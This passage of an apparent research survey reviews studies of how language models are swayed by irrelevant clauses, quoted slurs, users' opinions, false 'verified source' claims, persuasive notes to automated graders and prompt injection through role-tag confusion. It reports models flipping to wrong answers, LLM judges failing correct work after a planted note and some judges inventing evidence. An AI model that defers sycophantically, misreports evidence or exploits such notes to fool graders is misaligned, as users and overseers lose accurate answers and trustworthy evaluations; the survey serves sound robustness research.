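Some of the sensitivity comes from how answers are scored and has little to do with how a model understands the question. If a scoring program is designed to read a single letter and the model writes a sentence, the program may mark a correct answer wrong. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared four models on seven tasks, using five ways of presenting each prompt, and found that much of the variation in accuracy correlated with whether the program could read the answer.

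More capable models are generally less sensitive to layout. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison in which layout affected GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5 but still had some effect. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, expanded 100 school maths problems into 4,473 tests and reported that the stronger of four models coped well with paraphrases, typing errors and changes of format. Training models to follow instructions seems to help less. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites evidence that it raises average scores but leaves most of the sensitivity.

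### Irrelevant sentences in short problems

In most school maths problems, the solution needs every number, so a model may learn to use every number it finds. Suppose Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. She earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, or $18. If we add that five of the eggs are smaller than usual, she still earns $18, but a model that subtracts the five gets $8.

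In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that one such clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%. They hadn't released their problems, so Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, wrote new ones. They also added other kinds of clauses for comparison. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models wrote out their reasoning:

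| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-14B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, without a number | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Irrelevant, with a number in a neutral description | −5.2 | −2.1 | −7.6 |
| Irrelevant, with a number that seems to matter | −17.1 | −15.6 | −30.3 |
| Relevant, requiring one more step | −3.8 | −4.0 | −9.8 |

The seemingly relevant clause lowered Llama's accuracy from 95.0% to 78.0% and Gemma's from 85.9% to 55.6%, larger drops than those caused by a clause that made the problem take longer to solve. Extra text alone barely lowered accuracy. The researchers chose clauses plausible enough to distract, so a typical irrelevant sentence would probably cause a smaller drop.

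Activation patching suggests where the mistake occurs. Qu and Gomes took problems that Llama solved with the neutral clause but not with the distracting one, and copied the activations for the problem text from the first version into the second. This fully restored the probability of the right answer up to layer 22 of 80, but had almost no effect by layer 36. Other experiments indicate that in these layers the model selects which operations to perform, before it fills in the numbers. The distracting clause therefore seems to make the model select the wrong operations, which it then carries out.

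Doubling the output of 134 attention heads that suppressed this wrong plan corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for randomly chosen heads. But doubling the output of the heads that promoted it also corrected 33%, so the two groups don't have cleanly opposite roles.

Writing out the steps reduced the effect of the distracting clause but didn't eliminate it. When Llama had to answer immediately, the clause cut its accuracy from 24.1% to 14.0%, a loss of about two fifths. When it wrote out the steps, it lost less than a fifth of its accuracy.

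These three models date from 2024, and some newer ones do much better. *QMFOL* (2026) added 20 irrelevant rules to logic problems. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 54.7% without reasoning, but only from 98.1% to 96.4% with its reasoning set to high. Qwen3-32B lost about 26 points.

However, reasoning training doesn't always protect a model. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), two non-reasoning models, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 3 27B, answered every problem correctly even with 128 irrelevant rules. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model, fell to 65% accuracy with only 64. Golsefid also found large differences between models. GPT-4o-mini failed on irrelevant context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled well.

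The form of the training also matters. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tried several remedies on Qwen3-4B, using eleven tests with distracting material in the prompt. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered the mean score from 46.6 to 31.9. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, raised it to 47.7 when only right answers earned a reward and to 51.0 with an additional reward. (These are plain means of the listed scores. The paper's own averages show a much larger gain, from 35.7 to 55.5, but don't match those scores.)

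Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the names and numbers in the problems, found that accuracy fell, and concluded that models match patterns instead of reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this test with 20 of the original models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems also contained larger numbers, which accounted for four of those eight changes. This weakens the general conclusion, but Długosz and colleagues didn't retest irrelevant clauses, which Qu and Gomes show still cause errors.

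### Quoted words taken as the writer's own

When a moderator writes that they deleted a comment calling some group dumb, they are reporting an insult rather than making one. Philosophers call this mentioning words rather than using them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) considers two kinds of mention: attributing words to someone else and discussing a word itself. Hate speech detectors often fail to recognize either, so they flag people who quote a slur to condemn it.

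Slurs mislead classifiers in much the same way as word overlap does. Suppose 950 out of 1,000 posts containing a certain slur are abusive, and the other 50 quote the slur to object to it. A filter that flags all 1,000 posts is 95% accurate on them, but it wrongly flags all 50 objections.

HANS tests for a related error, in which a model treats every complete clause in a sentence as something the writer asserts. "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" doesn't imply that the actor slept. This shortcut still gives the right answer for 1,004 of the 1,062 MNLI pairs where it applies. After training on MNLI, BERT correctly rejected such conclusions from "if" clauses only 49% of the time.

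Such mistakes may not change overall statistics, even if they are serious for the people affected. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) measured the toxicity of replies that objected to hate speech. Removing quoted text and replacing slurs made little difference to the average, probably because few replies contained them. An average toxicity score is therefore a poor guide to how often a filter wrongly flags a quotation.

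Suitable training data can help. In the 2024 work on counterspeech, teaching a model to distinguish quoting abuse from using it reduced errors, and BERT handled embedded clauses much better after training on HANS-like examples. The contribution of scale and reasoning is less clear, because improvements on logic and maths problems don't show whether a newer model will recognise that a post is quoting the abuse it contains.

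## How do misleading frames change a model's judgment?

Misleading cues in ordinary text are mostly accidental, but people can also plant them. In adversarial framing, someone chooses the surrounding text to change a model's judgment of something without changing the thing itself. For example, someone might add a note to the first page of an essay calling it excellent, but the essay should get the same mark with or without the note.

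Misleading frames take several forms. A leading opinion is a user's statement of what they think the answer is. A claim of authority attributes an answer to an expert, a reference work or a "verified source". A note to the grader is text meant to raise or lower the score when a model grades someone's work. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. The first three affect what a model concludes, while prompt injection affects whose instructions it follows.

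### Measuring the effect of a frame

Researchers isolate a frame's effect by asking a model the same question with and without it. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) uses this comparison to define sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief. If a user says the capital of Australia is Canberra and the model agrees, that isn't sycophancy, because the model would have said so anyway.

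Many experiments report a flip rate:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{\text{answers right without the frame but wrong with it}}{\text{answers right without the frame}}$$

Random variation between runs can inflate this number. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time. Of the questions it gets right on the first try, it will get 10% wrong on the second, even with no misleading frame. If the researchers take the majority of three answers each time, this falls to 2.8%.

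### Leading opinions

Even a user's bare opinion can have a large effect on a model's answer. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include questions the models would have got wrong by themselves, so they don't measure how often the opinion changed an answer.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four newer models: the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added one sentence in favour of a wrong option. To make the test hard, they picked the wrong option that another model found most plausible. They varied only who supported that option.

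Every source changed some of the models' answers. The user's opinion had more influence than an unnamed third party's, but less than a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer followed the more credible source more often than the user.

A common explanation of sycophancy is that training on human ratings rewards a model for pleasing the user. If so, the user's opinion should matter less when the user can't see the reply. The researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and checked separately that the models understood the difference. The user's wrong suggestion had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against models adjusting each answer to its audience, but training on ratings could still have taught them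 a habit of agreeing with the user regardless of who sees the answer.

### When changing the answer is reasonable

Shapira and colleagues see sycophancy as an excess of something useful, since a model should revise its answer when it receives good evidence. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.90, a wrong option B 0.02, and the other eight 0.01 each. A source that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors fall evenly on the nine wrong options, chooses B. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of B is

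$$\frac{0.02\times 0.9}{0.02\times 0.9+0.98\times 0.1/9}\approx 0.62$$

so the model should switch to B, even though B is wrong. If the source is right only 20% of the time, the probability of B rises to just 0.04, and the model should keep its answer. The four models did follow a source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy for it.

A high flip rate can therefore be reasonable when the source appears reliable. But anyone can write that a source is reliable, so the claim should count for little unless the model has independent evidence for it.

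A low flip rate can also be misleading, because it can make a model look robust when it also rejects most suggestions from credible sources. In another test, half of the questions were ones the model had got wrong, and the added sentence supported the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. The more that instructions against sycophancy reduced agreement with the user, the more they tended to reduce agreement with credible sources.

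### Claims of authority

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, compared a note from a "verified source" with a user who claimed to be an expert. Both supported the same wrong answer to a trivia question, and the models replied in their own words. The second column of this table gives the flip rate for the source note. The last two columns come from a separate set of 1,024 questions and give the change in the share of wrong answers, in percentage points:

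| Model | Flip rate, source | Change, source | Change, user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 | −1.4 |

GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 barely responded to the user but often followed the source, so a test of sycophancy alone would have missed this effect. Qwen3.5-27B and two versions of OLMo had flip rates between 44.9% and 82.9% and responded to the user almost as strongly as to the source. Gemini was the only model that resisted both, although the scoring program could read only about 77% of its answers.

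The wording of the note also mattered. In all five openly available models, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a "verified" one changed the most. Each version named the same wrong answer, so the presence of a note alone can't explain the difference.

Studies differ on whether stated expertise makes a claim more persuasive. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical questions. Wrong endorsements did more harm as the endorser's expertise rose, and made the models more confident in their wrong answers. But *When Truth Is Overridden* found little difference between users who described themselves as beginners and those who said they were advanced, with changes of at most 4.4% for any model. The two results may be compatible, because a user's description of their own level is a different kind of evidence from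 an expert's endorsement.

### Do users and sources act through the same mechanism?

Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights that support sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using only examples in which the model gave in to a user, they chose 1,000 weights out of billions. When they set those weights to zero, the models gave in less often, and their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. But the models also became less likely to accept corrections, including correct ones, from experts, reference works and tools.

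Kumar and Chopra reached a seemingly opposite conclusion by removing two directions from a model's activations, the same operation as in amnesic probing. One direction came from prompts in which a source was wrong, and the other from prompts in which the user was wrong. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the source by 69.6 percentage points and agreement with the user by 16.8. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with the source by 10.8 points and agreement with the user by 41.6.

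The separation was less clear in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user by 37.2 points, slightly more than removing the user direction did (33.8).

Both sets of results fit a mechanism with a shared part and a specific part. When Shapira and colleagues repeated their search using only examples with credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. When they repeated it with new examples of sycophancy, 70–85% were the same. Kumar and Chopra's two directions were very similar, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. Reducing sycophancy can therefore weaken useful updating and still leave a model vulnerable to a false claim of authority.

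### Text addressed to an automated grader

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' output. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to wrong solutions of maths problems, without changing the mathematics, and had 14 models score them from 0 to 5. The paper gives detailed results for four of the graders on six sets of problems. Appeals to the grader's past judgments raised the average score in 22 of these 24 cases, and claims that an expert had checked the solution raised it in 18.

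The graders are all old models now, and the increases in their scores were small. The largest was 8%, when GPT-3.5's average on one set rose from 3.88 to 4.19. Appeals to pity raised the score in only 7 of the 24 cases, so the added length can't by itself explain the increases. Appeals to past judgments raised scores from the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 more than scores from the 14-billion-parameter version on all six sets, so the larger model wasn't safer.

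A label can have a larger effect than a persuasive sentence. In one test in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five models compared two summaries from the same language model, but labels attributed one to an older kind of system. The labels shifted 29% to 51% of the probability towards the verdict they favoured. The shift was larger when models were prompted to reason step by step, reaching 71% for one model.

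These graders could only read. A grader that can run code and inspect files might be expected to rely on what it finds. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this with four models that judged whether an AI agent had completed a task:

1. The judge examines the agent's work with its tools and gives a verdict. The researchers repeat this three times and take the majority.
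2. They add a note saying that an expert has already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.
3. The judge examines the same work three more times.
4. An automatic check, independent of the judge, establishes which verdict is right.

The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, a judge queried a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had been copied correctly, but still failed the work.

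The researchers had three models compare each judge's work with and without the note and classify what had gone wrong. In 67% of the harmful changes by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, the judge investigated and stated the right conclusion, then gave the verdict in the note. The two openly available judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. The exact shares are uncertain because Opus 4.7 was one of the models that did the classifying.

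The two Claude judges' verdicts changed somewhat more often when the judge had done more work (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23). Unclear cases probably take more work and are also easier to overturn, so these correlations don't show that investigating does harm.

Brown and colleagues also varied the note, using Sonnet 4.6. Claiming that a fault was present had much more effect than asking the judge to check for it. A note that named a reviewer but made no claim had about the same effect as neutral text of the same length. The judgment therefore changes mainly because of the claim, and the reviewer's supposed expertise strengthens the claim's effect.

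### Does a warning protect the grader?

Brown and colleagues tried several remedies on Sonnet 4.6. A harmful change turns a right verdict into a wrong one, and a helpful change does the reverse:

| Remedy | Harmful changes | Helpful changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
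| Second check of every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

The warning worked best against harmful changes but also prevented most of the helpful ones. Its value depends on how often the notes are wrong. In this test, each note contradicted the judge, so either the judge or the note was right. If a share $w$ of the notes is wrong, then per hundred verdicts the warning prevents $13w$ harmful changes and $18(1-w)$ helpful ones. It therefore improves accuracy only if more than about 58% of the contradicting notes are wrong. That may be true of notes from an attacker but probably not of notes from a careful reviewer.

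Warning a model about a misleading frame doesn't always help. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined LLM graders that could see an earlier score. It tested remedies on one combination of model and task, where neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the earlier score's influence.

### Role tags and the instruction hierarchy

A chat system or agent combines text from several sources into a single sequence of tokens. The software around the model labels each stretch of text with special markers called role tags. These tags usually distinguish the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the model's own reasoning, its answers, and the output of tools such as a web search.

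The tags support an instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. Developers train the model to give the system prompt priority over the user's messages and to treat tool output as information rather than instructions. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a command, the model should not carry out the command.

The tags that mark the boundary between roles are ordinary input to the network, so they constrain it only as far as it has learned to respond to them. The attention mask, by contrast, makes it impossible for a position to use later tokens.

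### How models represent who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how models represent these roles internally. They trained a linear probe to identify the tag around a passage from the activation at each token. In real conversations, text with a user tag usually also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on conversations could learn the style instead of the tag. The researchers therefore used passages from ordinary web pages and put each one inside all five kinds of tags, so that only the tag differed.

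They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The table shows the average probability that the probe gave to "own reasoning" for the passages that really were the model's reasoning:

| Tags around the text | "Own reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around the whole conversation | 85% |

With correct tags, the user's messages had a reading of only 3% and the model's answers 5%, so the probe could tell the roles apart. Removing the tags or replacing them with wrong ones made almost no difference. With the wrong tags, the probe gave the reasoning passages only a 2% probability of being "user" text. Only the tags had changed, so the reading must have come mainly from the text itself, which suggests that the model infers who is speaking largely from style.

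A broader test used 200 real conversations and four models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the researchers put users' messages inside tool tags, the probes still gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88% and "tool" at most 20%.

Style is one cue, but for the system prompt, position mattered most. The probe's "system" reading fell steadily as tokens came later in the text, and inserting system tags had no effect on it. Ye and colleagues suggest that this decline is why models follow long system prompts less reliably.

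In the researchers' tests, attacks succeeded more often when the probes showed more confusion of this kind.

### What the probes can establish

The design rules out the common problem of a probe learning only the topic or style of its training examples. It shows that a tag and the matching style push the activations in a similar direction. But it doesn't show that the network has lost the information about the tag, which could also be stored in a direction this probe doesn't measure. A probe trained on every combination of style and tag could check for that.

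A probe reading also doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. The link with successful attacks makes it likely that the confusion affects the model's behaviour, but that link comes from changing the text, which may affect behaviour in other ways too. Activation patching would test this more directly.

The 85%, 83% and 85% readings come from one conversation with one model. The four models in the broader test are all openly available and have roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

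### Does training on role separation help?

Training models to respect the tags is an obvious remedy, but it can teach them another shortcut. According to Ye and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned this way can come to rely on position rather than roles. For example, if the trusted instruction always comes first in the training examples, the model can learn to obey whatever comes first. Other proposals repeat the source label throughout the text or add role information to every token's vector. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to test whether such methods separate tags from style or only teach the model to recognise more attacks.

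A model that perceived roles reliably could still believe false claims. Kumar and Chopra point out that a model could refuse every instruction in a retrieved document and still accept its false account of the facts. The instruction hierarchy doesn't prevent this because it only determines which instructions to follow.

### Why test scores overstate safety

Developers often measure resistance to prompt injection with a fixed set of known attacks. Ye and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues, in which human testers and adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with nearly perfect scores on standard tests. These results predate the models of late 2026 and are weak evidence of how well those models resist attack, but the reasons for the gap between test scores and actual resistance apply to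 any fixed test.

A model can learn to recognise the injection attacks in a test, or others like them, without learning to tell instructions from data. Its score is then a poor guide to how it will handle an attack with different wording. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that models detect injections partly through shallow cues such as particular words.

Another is that a fixed test gives each attack one chance, while a real attacker can try again. Suppose a model resists 99% of attempts. If 100 attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

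$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

Real attempts aren't independent. A hundred similar attempts may all fail for the same reason, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better. To be informative, a score therefore has to be reported with how many attempts the attackers had and whether they could adapt.

Developers can also limit the damage from a successful injection by restricting which tools an agent may use. How much this protects the user depends on which actions the agent can still take.
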